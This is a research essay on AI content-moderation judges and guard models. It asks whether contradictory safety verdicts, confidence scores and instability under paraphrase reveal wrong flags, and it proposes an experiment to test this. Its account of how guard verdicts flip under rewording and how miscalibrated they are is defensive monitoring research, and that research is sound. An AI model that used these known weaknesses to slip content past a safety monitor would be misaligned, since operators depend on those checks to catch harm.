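If the strengths of two texts differ by 0.1, the stronger text wins 52% of comparisons, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95%. A judge that reverses its verdict on the close pair does little harm to the ranking, but a reversal on the distant pair is probably a mistake. In a simulation where every judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs, rankings were much worse when the disagreements fell on distant pairs. The overall rate can therefore be misleading. Gemma 3 4B kept its choice on only 22% of readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well (0.68 and 0.69).

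A mistake on a borderline case matters more for a safety flag than for a ranking, because the flag determines whether the message is blocked. Even so, contradictions on borderline cases are weaker evidence of a faulty judge. Labeling an explicit death threat "safe, severity 5" suggests a serious fault, while labeling an ambiguous joke "safe, severity 2" does not tell an auditor much. An auditor comparing judges should therefore report the contradiction rate on clear cases separately.

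General ability could also explain the correlations, since neither study controls for it. More capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so a consistency score may add no information beyond an ordinary benchmark score.

### Giving more weight to coherent people

Researchers who combine human forecasts have studied coherence and accuracy in the same data. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), by Predd and others, improved group forecasts in sports and economics by giving more weight to people whose probabilities were coherent. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from roughly 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility gave more accurate results than making the estimates coherent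 without weights.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and others asked 58 students to rate the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements included "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same claim about Buzz Aldrin, and the claim that it was one or the other. Since the two men can't both have been first, the third probability should equal the sum of the first two.

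Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers. They measured incoherence as the distance d to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, and one of their formulas for a person's weight was:

weight = e^(−βd)

If a student answers 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, those answers are 0.115 away from the nearest coherent ones, about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.97. With β set to 10, that student gets a weight of 0.32, while a coherent student gets 1. Collins and colleagues made everyone's answers coherent before applying the weights, so the gains they report don't come from making the answers coherent.

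Weights based on each student's coherence about the same topic reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with an unweighted average, the best result among many combinations of settings. Weights based on coherence about the other 59 topics gave a small gain for one group of students and almost none for the other. Coherence was a much better guide to who probably knew the answer to a particular question than to who was generally accurate.

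One of the two groups rated related statements one after another, and the other rated them far apart, with all the other topics in between. Coherence predicted accuracy better when the statements were far apart. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer stay coherent without trying, while people who are guessing can stay coherent only if they remember their earlier answers. Even when the statements are far apart, someone who is confidently wrong will be coherent, and so will someone who answers 50% to both a statement and its negation.

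A judge that writes its category just after its flag can make the two match even when both are wrong, much as a student who rates related statements consecutively can keep the ratings consistent. The analogy suggests that agreement between separate heads or separate calls should be better evidence of a correct flag than agreement within one output. No experiment has tested this on safety judges.

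### Consistency checks on forecasting models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran the equivalent test on language models. They asked eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to give probabilities in separate calls for logically related questions drawn from prediction markets and news articles. They compared each model's violations of ten rules with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts.

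The table gives the correlation between violations and forecasting error for some of the rules. Each cell has two numbers, one scoring a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it and the other by a statistical measure of its size.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
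| P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The combined consistency score predicted forecasting accuracy moderately well. General ability explains part of that relationship, but probably not all. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, slightly less than the combined consistency scores did.

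For safety judges, the results for individual rules matter more than the total. The implication rule has the same form as the subcategory rule, and the "A or B" rule has the same form as the relation between a flag and its categories, since a text is unsafe if any category applies. Consistency with these two rules predicted accuracy only weakly, and on news questions, consistency with the "or" rule predicted lower accuracy. The best predictor was consistency with a rule about conditional probabilities, which few safety judges report.

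Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by asking it several related questions, adjusting the probabilities until they were consistent, and returning the adjusted answer. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate. In the study of thirteen judges, having a model write one set of criteria per question and reuse it reduced changes of verdict after a swap by 16.1%. The study calls this a performance boost, but the forecasting result shows why accuracy needs to be checked separately from consistency.

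### What does not carry over to safety verdicts

The forecasting models and the judges in the comparison studies gave related answers in separate calls, so the correlations between contradiction and error may not hold when a judge returns its fields in one report.

Forecasters also state probabilities, so researchers can tell a small inconsistency from a large one. A safety report often contains only yes/no verdicts, so the record "safe, violence" looks the same whether the overall "unsafe" flag scored 0.49 or 0.01.

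Unlike a forecast, which events eventually prove right or wrong, a safety verdict can depend on how an annotator reads an ambiguous policy. In those cases, a study that scores contradictory reports against one annotator's label would count defensible flags as errors.

The Brier score also penalizes false alarms and missed harm in the same way. If contradictions mostly expose false alarms, using them could improve a safety judge's average accuracy without reducing missed harm.

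### Confidence and stability under paraphrase

An operator who can see the judge's probabilities already has another warning sign. If the flag scores 0.52 against a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is doubtful whatever the category field contains. The usual criticism is that guard models are overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. It grouped verdicts into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a guard is 95% confident in 1,000 verdicts and 800 are right, the gap is 15 points.

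WildGuard, the best guard on prompts, had an average gap of 14.4 points, and the best guard on responses had an average gap of 11.4. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 but had a gap of 34.9 points.

Confidence could still be a good way to find errors despite these gaps. A guard could report 99% on the verdicts it gets right and 95% on those it gets wrong. Its confidence would be badly calibrated, but an operator who reviewed everything below 97% would catch every mistake. Liu and colleagues reduced the gap with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant. This changes the confidence figures but not their order, so it can't make confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Comparing confidence with contradictions as predictors of wrong verdicts requires a measure of that separation, such as the AUROC.

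A verdict that changes under paraphrase is a third warning sign. If two sentences mean the same thing and the guard labels one safe and the other unsafe, at least one verdict is wrong, as with a contradiction. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword chatbot responses and counted how often at least one rewording changed a guard's verdict. For the larger Llama Guard 3 model, the verdict changed for 0.25% of responses that the guard had confidently labeled safe, 83% of those with middling scores and 50% of those it had confidently labeled unsafe. Paraphrasing therefore exposed unstable verdicts that the guard's confidence scores did not reveal.

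Stability, like coherence, does not guarantee correct verdicts. The larger ShieldGemma model changed its verdict less often than the larger Llama Guard 3 model (30% against 45%, averaged over the three confidence bands), but it was right on only 48% of a labelled test set, compared with 72% for Llama Guard. Pinneri and Louizos also trained guards to give every rewording the average score of its group. This made verdicts much more stable, partly because the guards moved towards calling everything safe, but accuracy fell. A more cautious target, which leaned towards the less safe scores in most cases, raised accuracy for five of the six guards and reduced the calibration gap by up to 40%.

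Paraphrasing also takes more work. Checking ten rewordings requires ten extra calls to the guard, plus writing them and confirming that they mean the same thing. Comparing the fields of one report takes almost no work, so contradictions could be worth using even if they reveal fewer errors. Neither study counts contradictions, so it is unknown how the three signs compare on the same verdicts.

### A test that would settle the question

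The missing experiment would test whether a contradiction still predicts a wrong flag among cases of equal difficulty and confidence. It should use at least one judge with separate heads and one that writes its fields in sequence, and save the raw outputs before any override rule changes them.

Several annotators would label each text under the judge's own policy without seeing its report. The study should measure each text's difficulty using sources other than the judge, such as the share of annotators who disagree and the error rate of unrelated judges. The outcome to predict is a wrong flag. Predicting "any wrong verdict" would be pointless, because outputs that break a strict rule must include at least one wrong verdict.

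The analysis could then fit:

ln(odds that the flag is wrong) = a + b × contradiction + f(confidence) + g(difficulty)

Here contradiction is 1 if the report is contradictory and 0 if it is coherent, and f and g are curves fitted to the data. If b is zero, a contradiction doesn't change the odds that the flag is wrong, and if b is 0.7, it doubles them. Confidence should mean the flag's score alone, because when separate heads have fixed thresholds, the flag and category scores together determine whether the report is contradictory. Holding both scores fixed would leave no variation in contradiction to test. Researchers should estimate b separately for "safe" with a category and "unsafe" without one, since a wrong flag is a missed harm in the first case and a false alarm in the second.

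A simpler version would pair each contradictory report with a coherent one with the same flag and similar confidence and difficulty. If the flag were wrong in 30% of the contradictory reports and 20% of their partners, detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 290 reports in each group. LionGuard 2 returned "safe" with a category on about 300 of 43,075 benchmark texts, so a data set of about 43,000 texts would be roughly enough for one judge.

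Comparing judges would take a separate experiment, with the judge rather than the text as the unit of analysis. All the judges would have to return the same fields on the same texts under one policy. Researchers would then test whether a judge's contradiction rate on clear cases correlates with its error rate, controlling for its general ability and the share of texts it flags. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 judges, more than twice as many as in either of the studies that rank judges by consistency.
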